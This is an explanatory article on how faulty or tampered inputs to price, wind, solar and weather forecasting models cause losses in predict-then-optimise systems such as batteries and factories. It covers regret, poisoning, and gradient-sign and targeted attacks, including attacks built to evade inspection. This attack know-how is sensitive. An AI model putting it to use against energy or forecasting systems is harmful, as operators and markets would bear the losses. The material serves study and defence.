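# How corrupted forecast inputs turn into financial losses in predict-then-optimise systems

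## From input data to realised profit: the parts of the system

Many businesses must commit to a plan before they know the prices or demands that will determine its profit. For example, a battery operator bids today for tomorrow's electricity, a factory fixes its production schedule, and a fund chooses its holdings. In a common approach called predict-then-optimise, a statistical model forecasts the unknown quantities, and an optimiser (a program that searches the permitted plans for the best one) then picks a plan as if the forecast were true. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists routing, inventory control, pricing and healthcare operations among the uses of this approach.

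The forecast depends on data, which can be wrong because a thermometer fails, a feed repeats yesterday's values, or someone deliberately alters a number. The optimiser does not check for these errors, since it works only from the forecast. An error in the data may therefore change the plan and reduce profit, or it may cause no loss.

### The steps and their notation

Let z stand for the inputs, meaning everything the model reads on the day. The model m turns them into a forecast ĉ = m(z), a list with one number for each unknown price or quantity. When the unknowns are prices, the profit of a plan x is

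π(x, c) = c·x − k(x)

where c·x multiplies each price by the amount sold at that price and adds up the results (purchases count as negative sales), and k(x) is the operating cost, such as wear or trading fees. The optimiser returns x\*(ĉ), the permitted plan with the highest π(x, ĉ). Then the true values c arrive, and the plan earns its realised profit, π(x\*(ĉ), c). The forecast affects the choice of plan and nothing else, because the market pays the true prices.

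Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, built a complete pipeline of this kind for factories that shift their electricity use to cheap hours (demand response). Their input z contains day-ahead forecasts of electricity load, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output, and the previous day's prices. A neural network with about 374,000 parameters uses these to predict 24 hourly prices for the German market. A scheduling program then sets the factory's power use for each hour, within limits on power, ramping and storage, while keeping the day's total production fixed. They calculate the electricity bill using the actual market prices.

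### A battery with two trading hours

A much smaller system has all the same parts. A battery must start and end half full, and can move 10 MWh in either direction between two hours. It can buy first and sell later, sell stored energy first and refill later, or stay idle. Wear costs €1 for every MWh cycled.

Suppose the true prices are €50 per MWh in the earlier hour and €54 in the later one. With a perfect forecast, the battery buys 10 MWh for €500, sells them for €540 and incurs €10 of wear, so it earns €30. In the notation above, c = (50, 54), x = (−10, 10), c·x = 40 and k(x) = 10. Because the battery sells exactly as much as it buys, all its income comes from the €4 difference between the two prices, called the spread.

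Studies of electricity forecasting use similar batteries. The one in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023) holds 2 MWh, starts half charged, and returns to that level if its one purchase and one sale both go through. Both this battery and the one in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) are 90% efficient in each direction. These losses would make the trade at €50 and €54 unprofitable, because each MWh taken from storage would cost 50 / 0.9 = €55.56 to put there and bring in only 0.9 × 54 = €48.60. The 2025 study also includes a cost of €50 per battery cycle, but puts a realistic figure closer to €100. The two-hour battery leaves out energy losses and has a low wear cost to keep the arithmetic simple.

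### Regret, and the extra loss from corruption

Regret is the profit that a better plan would have added:

R(ĉ) = π(x\*(c), c) − π(x\*(ĉ), c)

The regret is never negative, since no permitted plan beats x\*(c) at the true prices. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) introduced the same quantity for cost-minimisation problems in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, and much of the literature calls it the SPO loss after their title. When several plans tie for best under the forecast, the regret depends on which one the optimiser returns, so they also gave a second definition that does not depend on that choice and is never smaller than the first.

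*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) uses a two-period battery to show that regret and forecast error can move in opposite directions. The battery can buy 1 MWh in the first period and sell it in the second, at a total trading cost of 4. The true prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast is 7 and 14. The forecast spread of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades, earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 and has zero regret. Now suppose the market has a price cap of 10, so the operator trims the forecast to 7 and 10. The mean squared error falls from 10 to 2, but the forecast spread falls to 3, which is less than the trading cost. The battery stays idle, and regret rises to 1, the whole available profit.

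Some regret remains even with the best possible forecast. Mukherjee and Panda split expected regret into a part that no forecast could remove with the information available and a part that a better method could remove. The two-hour battery illustrates the first part. Suppose the earlier price is still €50, but the later price is equally likely to be €60 or €48. The later price averages €54, so the best forecast is still €50 and €54, and the best plan is still to buy first. On a €60 day, that plan earns €90, the same as with perfect foresight. On a €48 day, it loses €30, whereas selling first, the best plan with perfect foresight, would have earned €10. The regret is therefore zero on €60 days and €40 on €48 days, or €20 on average.

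Corruption needs its own measure, kept apart from this ordinary regret. Let z̃ be the corrupted inputs and c̃ = m(z̃) the forecast the model makes from them. The extra loss compares the plan from the honest forecast with the plan from the corrupted one, both valued at the true prices:

L = π(x\*(ĉ), c) − π(x\*(c̃), c)

Total regret under corruption is then R(ĉ) + L. The extra loss L is zero whenever both forecasts lead to the same plan, and it can be negative. On a €48 day, if a corruption made the battery sell first, the operator would earn €10 instead of losing €30, so L would be −€40. That is the lowest L could be that day, because a corruption can at most cancel the regret of the uncorrupted forecast.

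Corruption sometimes helps by chance in simulations of whole markets too. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) compares the hourly operating cost of an electricity pool with and without an attack of strength 3%. The attack raised costs overall, but the change was close to zero in most hours, and in some "benefit hours" the attack lowered costs. A single day's accounts are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a fault does, and an operator needs the average over many days. How the battery's plan responds to a corrupted forecast depends on the geometry of linear programmes.

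### What counts as a loss

Whether a corrupted plan has lost money depends on the plan it is compared with. For example, a factory might pay €10,000 for electricity at constant load, €9,200 if it shifts production using an uncorrupted forecast, and €9,000 with perfect foresight. If a corrupted forecast leads to a bill of €9,600, the factory saves €400 compared with constant load, but loses €400 compared with the uncorrupted forecast and €600 compared with perfect foresight.

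| Compared with | Bill | The corrupted plan's €9,600 is |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | €9,000 | €600 worse |
| Honest forecast | €9,200 | €400 worse |
| Constant load | €10,000 | €400 better |

The €600 is regret, which includes €200 from ordinary forecast error as well as the loss from the corruption. The €400 in the second row is the extra loss, which measures the effect of the fault alone. The last row shows whether the factory should have switched the whole system off. On these numbers, it should not have, even with bad data.

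Kortmann and Cramer combine the last two comparisons into one ratio, the share of the savings that survives an attack. Here it is (10,000 − 9,600) / (10,000 − 9,200), or 50%. The ratio needs careful interpretation when the savings without an attack are small. In their simulations of November 2024 with no attack, flexible operation saved between 3.2% and 8.3% of the constant-load bill, depending on the plant's spare capacity. A fault that added 1% of that bill to costs would look minor in the accounts but would erase roughly an eighth to a third of those savings.

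An idle battery earns zero. If an operator's plan would earn €30 with uncorrupted inputs, corruption that reduces profit by €30 leaves the operator breaking even. With any larger reduction, the operator would have done better to leave the battery idle. A factory must buy electricity whatever it does, so its baseline is running at constant load.

### How inputs become corrupted

Many corruptions are accidental. A sensor may drift or stick, or a feed may stall so that the model uses Monday's wind forecast on Tuesday. Correct values can also be matched to the wrong times. After the German day-ahead market moved from hourly to quarter-hourly trading in October 2025, software that still assumed 24 intervals a day would have mislabelled the prices.

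Errors can also occur in the historical records a model learns from. Each record pairs past inputs with the outcome that followed, which is called the label. A model might estimate a typical price by averaging 100 past prices, all of them €50. If a misplaced decimal point turns one of them into €5,000, the estimate rises to €99.50. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, describe data sets in which a small fraction of points are wrong "either due to malice or simple error", and note that a plain average is fragile in both cases.

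Deliberate tampering comes in two forms:

- An *evasion attack* alters the inputs of a model that has already finished training. The model m stays as it was, z becomes z̃, and the forecast becomes m(z̃). Studies usually limit the change to any single input, often in units of that input's standard deviation, and call the limit the attack rate, ε. A small ε stands for an attack that a person looking at the data might miss.
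- A *poisoning attack* alters the data on which the model trains. The inputs on the day can be perfectly honest, but training has produced a different model m̃, and the forecast is m̃(z). *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats this as a game with two levels, in which the attacker chooses bad records while anticipating how the defender will fit a model to them.

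An evasion attack stops working once the inputs are clean again, but poisoning persists until someone retrains the model on clean data. Among accidental faults, a broken thermometer acts like evasion and a mislabelled archive acts like poisoning. Unlike an accidental fault, which pushes the forecast in no particular direction, an attacker can look for the direction that does the most damage.

Much of the data comes from outside the firm, which makes tampering easier. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that forecasters of electricity demand mostly get temperatures from external services, which are easier to attack than the utility's own records. Kortmann and Cramer similarly observe that an attacker who alters public market data does not need to tamper with a factory's production schedule. Several of their inputs are forecasts from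 other people's models, so the original fault may lie in the systems that produced those forecasts.

### Documented cases

Unity, which makes software for video games and sells advertising inside them, described a costly data fault in its *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022). Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to determine a bid each time an advertising slot comes up, according to the market-news column *Story Stocks*, so a prediction leads directly to a financial decision. Unity reported that a platform fault had made the tool less accurate, and that it had lost the value of part of its training data, due in part to "ingesting bad data from a large customer". It estimated the combined impact of both problems at about $110 million for 2022, with 60% of it expected in the second quarter. This is a company's estimate of lost revenue, a looser measure than extra loss as defined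 above, but it gives an idea of the scale of losses that bad training data can contribute to.

A temperature sensor at the Charles de Gaulle airport weather station in Paris may have been tampered with in April 2026. Its readings jumped on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the second time from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Polymarket, an online betting platform, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and about $1.4 million had been bet in total on the two days. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported winnings of $14,000 and $20,000 on the two readings. Weather enthusiasts on an internet forum were among the first to raise the alarm, and Météo-France, the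 national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police. Nobody had confirmed the cause when the reports were published. The readings settled the bets directly, without passing through a forecasting model, but airports and insurers also rely on the station.

An error in the last stage of one firm's system can also enter other firms' forecasts as input data. On 23 November 2023 a trading firm accidentally offered 5,787 MW of generation in Finland at −€500 per MWh for every hour of the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) put Finland's consumption at the time at about 11,000 MW. The price was −€500 per MWh for ten hours, and the firm's parent company, World Kinect, later reported "extraordinary losses". The error was in an order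 rather than a forecast, but a model that uses the previous day's prices as inputs, like the one in Kortmann and Cramer's study, would have treated those ten hours as ordinary data when forecasting the following day. An automatic check for transmission errors would not have caught the problem, because every value would have matched the exchange's records.

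## How a change in the inputs changes the forecast

How far Finland's accidental −€500 prices would have moved the next day's forecast depends on how strongly the model responds to each of its price inputs. Write the change in the inputs as δ, so that z̃ = z + δ. For small changes, the new forecast is approximately

m(z + δ) ≈ m(z) + Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each forecast value and one column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which one forecast value changes as one input increases. For example, if raising the wind forecast by one standard deviation lowers the 18:00 price forecast by €3, the entry is −3. An error of 0.1 standard deviations in that wind forecast changes the price forecast by about €0.30.

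The two-hour battery earns the spread between the two hourly prices, so the difference between two rows of J matters more than either row alone. If a wrong gas price raises both price forecasts by €6, the forecast spread stays at €4, but if a wrong solar forecast lowers only the later one by €6, the spread falls to −€2.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows the arithmetic most clearly. Suppose the forecast is ĉ = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and each input may move by at most ε. The forecast can then move by at most

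ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

It moves this far when every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε.

Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +€0.40 or −€0.40 per standard deviation. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1 standard deviations, changing one input moves the forecast by at most €0.04. Changing all 100 can move it by €4, which is the battery's entire spread.

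Random errors of the same size do much less. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the forecast change is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = 0.1 × 0.40 × √100 = €0.40

The aligned change is ten times larger. When all weights have the same size, this ratio is √n, so it is 100 for a model with 10,000 inputs.

The errors cancel this way only if they are independent, and many faults produce errors that are not. Suppose all 100 weights are positive and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one weather service supplies every input. The standard deviation of the forecast change rises from €0.40 to €2.84. If a calibration fault makes every input 0.1 standard deviations too high, the forecast rises by the full €4 without any attacker.

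### Random and persistent errors in solar and weather models

Errors in real weather forecasts persist from hour to hour. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, found an average correlation of about 0.5 between an American weather model's sunlight error in one hour and its error in the next. They then added similar errors to the inputs of six solar forecasting models for 100 simulated plants in five climate zones. Simulating the plants removed other causes of error, such as dirty panels and broken inverters.

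With perfect weather inputs, LightGBM, a decision-tree model, had an error below 3% of average output in four of the five zones. When the typical sunlight error reached 30% of clear-sky sunlight, and more under cloud, LightGBM's error averaged about 27%. It made almost no difference whether the input errors persisted from hour to hour, because LightGBM processes each hour separately. GRU and PatchTST, two neural networks that process the whole sequence, filtered out independent errors much better, but their accuracy worsened as the errors became more persistent. A test that adds independent noise to each input would therefore understate these networks' errors on real weather data.

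Weather models differ even in their response to independent noise. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports tests that added random noise to the starting conditions, as large as each variable's standard deviation. Aurora and SFNO tended to remove the noise and return to realistic weather. Pangu's error also stabilised, but its weather was physically unrealistic, and GraphCast's error grew exponentially early in the forecast. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) reports that FourCastNetv2 kept the structure of its hurricane forecast under large random changes to its inputs.

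Errors can grow when a model forecasts in steps and uses each output as the next input. The Jacobians of the steps multiply together, so an error that grows by 10% per step is 6.7 times larger after 20 steps. The first-order approximation is unreliable for noise as large as a full standard deviation.

### Gradient-sign methods

An attacker who can calculate the model's gradient does not have to rely on chance to align the changes. Let ℓ(m(z), c) be a measure of forecast error, such as the squared error. Its gradient with respect to the inputs shows whether raising each input would increase or reduce the error. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full allowance in the direction that increases it:

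z̃ = z + ε · sign(∇ℓ(m(z), c))

The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the limit applies to each input separately, and even an input with a weak effect adds a little to the total. For a linear model with one output, the result is exactly the worst case calculated above.

In regression, the direction also depends on the existing forecast error. The gradient of the squared error is 2Jᵀ(ĉ − c), so the method pushes a single price forecast further from the true price, for example by raising one that is already €2 too high. With 24 hourly prices, the hours with the largest existing errors have the most influence on the direction.

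A neural network's gradient changes as the inputs move, so one large step may not be the most damaging. The iterated form takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, write it as

z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip{z⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ℓ(m(z⁽ᵗ⁾), c))}

where Clip brings any input that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the basic iterative method, also known as projected gradient descent.

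### Pushing a forecast away from the truth, or towards a chosen profile

The equations above describe an untargeted attack, which makes the forecast as wrong as possible but gives the attacker no control over its shape. A targeted attack replaces the true values c with a profile c′ that the attacker wants the model to forecast. It then steps in the opposite direction, to reduce the distance from c′:

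z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip{z⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇ℓ(m(z⁽ᵗ⁾), c′))}

Heinrich and colleagues also define an intermediate case, the semi-targeted attack, which increases the error while keeping the forecast within chosen bounds. The 2019 load-forecasting attack of Chen, Tan and Zhang is an example, because it pushes demand forecasts in one chosen direction.

Controlling the forecast's value helps an attacker avoid notice, because an uncontrolled forecast may be obviously absurd. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, hid the European heat wave of 2006 from a weather model by minimising the forecast temperature. The model then predicted only 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea. They note that an attacker could avoid such an implausible forecast by choosing a target temperature.

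An attacker who acts before the event does not know the true values, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use the model's uncorrupted forecast as the reference instead. For targeted attacks, they create the forecast the attacker wants by scaling the uncorrupted one, flipping it, adding a steady drift, or shifting it by a few time steps.

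These profiles would affect a battery very differently. Scaling the two-hour price forecast by 1.1 changes the forecast spread from €4 to €4.40, while flipping it changes the spread to −€4. Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the overall shape of a forecast were easier to produce than changes to a few time steps. This is a concern for battery operators because flipping is a change of overall shape.

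The same methods can be used to attack probabilistic forecasts. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) studied models that generate many possible futures for stock prices and electricity consumption. Their attack targets the expected value of a statistic computed from those futures. They estimate the gradient of that expected value from random samples because it has no exact formula.

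### Wind power forecasts

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two wind power forecasting models by changing only the wind speeds in their inputs, each by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. One model forecasts output for the whole of Germany from maps of 100 × 85 wind speeds, using five hourly maps for each forecast hour. The other forecasts a single wind farm's output from its past output and one wind speed for each of the next eight hours.

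| Forecast error, % of installed capacity | National model | Single-farm model |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 5.24 | 12.90 |
| Random noise | 5.22 | 13.01 |
| Untargeted gradient attack | 46.18 | 15.30 |

The random noise had almost no effect on either model, even though the researchers drew it 100 times and kept the most damaging draw. The comparison somewhat understates the effect random errors can have, because scaling Gaussian noise so that its largest value meets the limit changes most wind speeds by less than the gradient attack does.

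The researchers suspect that the models differ because of their number of inputs. The linear calculation supports this explanation. The national model uses 42,500 wind speeds for each forecast hour, and with that many inputs the calculation gives aligned changes about 206 times the effect of random ones. With the single-farm model's eight wind speeds, the ratio is 2.8. But the two models also differ in design and data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of input count.

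On the power curve of a common turbine, a 0.5 m/s change in wind speed should alter output by at most 10% of rated power. A national model that responded like that turbine would therefore have reached an error of at most about 15%. The national model's error exceeded 46%, so most of its response had no basis in how turbines work. The single-farm model stayed within its corresponding limit.

The targeted attacks gave a similar result. Small changes to the wind speeds moved the national forecast close to the profile the attacker chose, whether rising, falling, constant or zigzag. In one example with the single-farm model, the forecast did not closely match the target until the limit on the changes was 20 times larger. At that limit, the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as they would if the wind had really changed. Training on attacked examples made the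 national model far less sensitive to attacks but somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Machine-learned weather models

Wind and solar forecasts start from weather forecasts, which increasingly come from learned models with millions of inputs. Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a Google model that describes the atmosphere with more than 5 million values on a global grid and forecasts from two successive states. They required the changes to each variable to average zero across the grid. They also capped the increase in noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the gap between a short-range forecast and the weather state later assembled from observations.

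The researchers chose 100 populated places and tried to create false extremes there two days ahead. At the largest permitted noise level, the average changes in the forecast were:

- 30.7 m/s of extra wind, averaged over 12 hours
- 24.6°C of extra heat
- 221 mm of extra rain in 12 hours

Noise of about 0.08% was enough on average to produce an extreme forecast for wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain.

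These figures show how sensitive the model is, but they assume a very capable attacker. The experiment changed the finished grid directly. A real attacker who controlled one satellite would have to send false readings through data assimilation, which combines observations from many sources into the grid, and might not be able to produce the exact pattern needed. The attacker also needs the full model, although Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because developers generally publish leading weather models openly.

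*Forecasting Fails* (2025) also describes AI weather models as highly vulnerable to changes in their starting conditions. Such changes could add false weather events to a forecast, or remove or mistime real ones. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on the forecast for a chosen place. The attack splits the data into components in space and time and controls how much each one changes, which keeps the altered inputs close to the originals.

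When one model's forecast is an input to another, the models' sensitivities multiply. In Kortmann and Cramer's price model, the error in the forecast price is approximately the product of the two models' Jacobians and the original change in the weather data.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with *white-box* access knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate its gradient. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe forecasts. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time, and seeing how the forecast responds, but this takes many queries when there are thousands of inputs. Alternatively, the attacker can try changes in various directions and keep those that increase the error.

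Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of access on six time-series foundation models. These models train on large collections of data from many fields and can forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. The table shows the added error as a multiple of the error without an attack, so 1.00 means the error doubled. Each figure is an average over several attack sizes.

| Model | White-box, electricity | White-box, solar | Black-box, electricity | Black-box, solar |
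|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 48.79 | 1.45 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | not reported | not reported | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | not reported | not reported | 0.53 | 1.64 |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort input values into discrete steps, which limits the use of gradients. The black-box attack hurt TimeMoE more than the white-box attack did. TimeMoE sends inputs to different sub-networks, and Zhang and colleagues think this may disrupt the gradient. A model can therefore do well against a gradient attack because its gradient is a poor guide to harmful input changes, yet still be sensitive to changes that another method can find.

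Zhang and colleagues limit each change to ε times the variance of the input series, whereas most studies use the standard deviation. For a series with a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 100, so ε = 0.25 allows a change of 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. For a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, it allows only 0.025 standard deviations. If the series is standardised first, the variance and standard deviation both equal 1, but the tested values of 0.25 to 1 still exceed the 0.15 used in the wind study. The table is therefore better evidence about which models are more sensitive than about the damage from barely visible changes.

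The forecasts were usually most sensitive to the most recent input values. With 512 past values instead of 128, the models were more accurate when not under attack, but their error under a white-box attack on half the values was more than seven times as large. This is consistent with the linear model, where every additional input with a nonzero weight adds to the largest possible change in the forecast.

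### Physical limits and inspection

Few real inputs can rise or fall freely. Sunlight, for example, cannot be negative and must be zero at night. Chen and colleagues therefore make each sunlight error proportional to the sunlight expected from a clear sky, so the error is zero at night. They leave the sun's position unchanged, since anyone can calculate it. They also recalculate direct and diffuse sunlight from the altered total, because changing all three separately could produce a combination that never occurs.

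Such limits reduce the largest possible change in the forecast. If a linear model has 24 hourly sunlight inputs and 10 of those hours are dark, only the other 14 weights count towards the sum. An automatic check for impossible values enforces these limits whether the corruption is accidental or deliberate.

When data arrive continuously, timing further restricts what an attacker can change. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, by Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, studies a model that predicts how much capacity a mobile network needs from its last six traffic measurements. The attacker cannot rewrite past measurements or see future traffic. At each step, the attacker can only add traffic, remove some, or do nothing, and the total cannot fall below its minimum. Even so, when the attacker could predict future traffic accurately, changes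 equal to 10% of peak traffic raised the model's loss, which combines the costs of providing too much and too little capacity, from 0.13 to 0.31.

Because each forecast uses the six most recent measurements, one bad reading from an ordinary fault remains among the inputs for six successive forecasts. A fault that lasts ten minutes can therefore affect an hour of planning.

Human inspection works best against large or abrupt changes. A reviewer would probably notice a temperature that jumps by 20°C, but the gradient attacks spread their effect over thousands of small changes. Imgrund and colleagues tested a detector on their own attack under theoretically ideal conditions, and its success rate stayed below 3.1%. Checking the average of each variable would not help, because the changes made by their attack average zero.

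### How one training record changes later forecasts

Poisoning affects the forecast through the model's fitted parameters, θ. The standard tool for estimating this effect is the influence function, which Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, apply to training sets with some corrupted labels. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n records, and record j then receives a small extra weight h. The parameters move by approximately

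Δθ ≈ −h · H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

where ∇ℓⱼ is the gradient of that record's loss with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss curves around the fitted values. Where the curvature is slight, the data do little to fix the parameters, and one record can move them further. Multiplying Δθ by the forecast's sensitivity to the parameters gives the change in a later forecast. Setting h = −1/n estimates the effect of removing the record.

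For a linear model trained on squared error, the change in the forecast at a new input z simplifies to

Δĉ ≈ −h · rⱼ · κ(z, zⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the fitted value minus the recorded label, and κ measures how closely the new input resembles the training input, adjusted for how the inputs vary across the whole data set. A record therefore has a large influence when the model fits it badly and its input resembles the new one.

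The earlier average of 100 prices, one of which had a misplaced decimal point, is a simple test of the formula. The only input is a constant, so κ = 1, and the bad record has r = €99.50 − €5,000 = −€4,900.50. The formula predicts that removing this record will lower the estimate by about €49, close to the true fall of €49.50.

In a linear model, an error of η in one record's label, with its weight unchanged, changes the forecast by exactly κη/n, where n is the number of records. For example, suppose a model predicts prices from wind speed using 1,000 records, with wind speed measured in standard deviations from its mean. For a forecast at wind speed s and an error in a record with wind speed sⱼ, κ = 1 + s·sⱼ. If the record comes from a very windy day, with sⱼ = 3, and its price is €100 too high, the error changes the forecast by €0.10 × (1 + 3s).

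| Wind on the forecast day | κ | Change in price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Very windy, s = 3 | 10 | +€1.00 |
| Average, s = 0 | 1 | +€0.10 |
| Very calm, s = −3 | −8 | −€0.80 |

The false price raises forecasts for windy hours and lowers them for calm ones, so it changes the difference between the forecasts for a very windy hour and a very calm one by €1.80.

Influence functions are less reliable for neural networks, because the theory assumes a loss with a single, smoothly curved minimum. The estimate also becomes less accurate as the change in the training data grows. In the linear example, however, the effects of label errors add up. Ten such records would raise the very windy forecast by €10 if all their prices were €100 too high. If the errors had random signs, the typical change would be about €3.

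## Why a linear plan changes in jumps, and what a jump costs

Ten mislabelled records can move a price forecast by €10, but the loss depends on how the new forecast changes the optimiser's plan. For a battery or a flexible factory, the optimiser usually solves a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The best plan stays exactly the same over a range of forecasts, then jumps to a different plan when the forecast leaves that range.

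### Corners and cones

In a linear programme, each extra unit of the same change to a plan adds the same amount to the forecast profit. With forecast prices of €50 and €54, the two-hour battery's forecast profit after wear is €3 on the first MWh it buys early and sells late, and €3 on the tenth. A change that raises the forecast profit therefore keeps raising it until the plan reaches a constraint, here the 10 MWh limit. This is why at least one optimal plan is always at a corner of the permitted set, where the constraints leave no room to go further.

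Three corners can be optimal for the battery: buy 10 MWh first, stay idle, or sell 10 MWh first. Staying idle is a corner because moving away from it in either direction adds wear costs. To keep the problem linear, the optimiser treats energy bought first and energy sold first as separate, non-negative quantities.

Each corner is the best plan for a set of forecasts. When the objective contains only prices multiplied by quantities, as in Liu's tutorial, this set is a cone. If a forecast is in the set, so is every positive multiple of it, because scaling all prices equally does not change which plan is best. Together the cones cover all possible forecasts and overlap only at their boundaries. Two forecasts in the same cone lead to the same plan, however far apart they are.

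The battery's wear cost stays at €1 when the prices change, so scaling the prices can change the plan. If both forecast prices fall to a fifth of their values, to €10 and €10.80, the spread is only €0.80, which is less than the wear cost, and the battery stays idle. The forecasts that lead to each plan therefore form a band. The battery buys first when the forecast spread is above €1, stays idle when it is between −€1 and €1, and sells first when it is below −€1. The bands become cones if the wear cost is treated as one more price, which the operator knows exactly.

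Regret is therefore zero whenever the forecast and the true prices share a cone, and the extra loss L is zero whenever the honest and corrupted forecasts share one. Since regret is constant inside each cone, its gradient with respect to the forecast is zero almost everywhere, so applying the gradient-sign method directly to regret would give an attacker no information about which way to push.

### Reduced costs and the distance to the next plan

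The useful quantity is how far the forecast is from the boundary of its cone. At a corner, the plan can move away only along certain edges of the permitted set. The reduced cost of an edge is the forecast profit lost for each unit of movement along it. If e is the change in the plan per unit of movement, and all costs are in the list c, the reduced cost for a cost-minimising plan is

s = ĉ·e

The corner is optimal as long as every edge's reduced cost is at least zero. Each edge therefore defines one face of the cone, and its reduced cost measures the slack left before the forecast reaches that face.

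When the battery buys first, it can move towards idleness by buying one MWh less early and selling one less late. This gives up the forecast spread but saves the wear, so

s = (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁) − 1 = 54 − 50 − 1 = €3 per MWh

In the work on noisy training labels described earlier, Zhang and colleagues turn this slack into a distance by dividing the reduced cost by the length of e. Here the two prices have coefficients +1 and −1, so the length is √2 and the distance is 3/√2 = 2.12. Raising the earlier forecast by €1.50 and lowering the later one by €1.50 moves the forecasts exactly this distance, because √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12.

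Studies of tampering usually limit the size of each change separately rather than the combined length of the changes. The divisor is then the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 2, so the smallest error in each price that brings the forecast to the boundary is 3/2 = €1.50.

The smallest such distance over all the edges is the *distance to degeneracy*, which Zhang and colleagues trace to *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, 2019). If this distance is larger than the possible forecast error, every forecast within that error leads to the same decision, a guarantee that *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma. An operator can calculate the distance each day from the forecast and the optimiser's constraints, without knowing the true prices.

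A full-day plan depends on many price comparisons between hours, and some of them are usually close. Suppose the battery buys in an hour forecast at €50, and another suitable hour is forecast at €50.40. Moving the purchase has a reduced cost of only €0.40, so raising the first forecast and lowering the second by just over €0.20 each is enough to cause the switch. If the uncorrupted forecast was right, the switch costs 10 × 0.40 = €4. Frequent changes of plan are therefore not evidence of large losses.

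### The two-hour battery under a growing error

Suppose the uncorrupted forecast equals the true prices, €50 and then €54, and a corruption raises the earlier forecast by d euros and lowers the later one by the same amount. The forecast spread is then 4 − 2d euros. The battery goes idle when d reaches 1.5 and the spread falls to €1, and it starts to sell first when d reaches 2.5 and the spread falls to −€1.

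| Change to the forecast | Forecast prices | Forecast spread | Plan | Realised profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €50.00, €54.00 | €4.00 | Buy first | €30 | €0 |
| d = 1.4 | €51.40, €52.60 | €1.20 | Buy first | €30 | €0 |
| d = 1.6 | €51.60, €52.40 | €0.80 | Idle | €0 | €30 |
| d = 2.4 | €52.40, €51.60 | −€0.80 | Idle | €0 | €30 |
| d = 2.6 | €52.60, €51.40 | −€1.20 | Sell first | −€50 | €80 |
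| d = 26 | €76.00, €28.00 | −€48.00 | Sell first | −€50 | €80 |
| €20 added to both | €70.00, €74.00 | €4.00 | Buy first | €30 | €0 |

At d = 2.6, each forecast price is about 5% wrong. The battery sells 10 MWh for €500, buys it back for €540 and incurs €10 of wear, which turns a €30 profit into a €50 loss. The optimiser makes this trade for a forecast profit of only €2. An error ten times larger would not increase the loss, because the battery is already trading as much as it can in the wrong direction.

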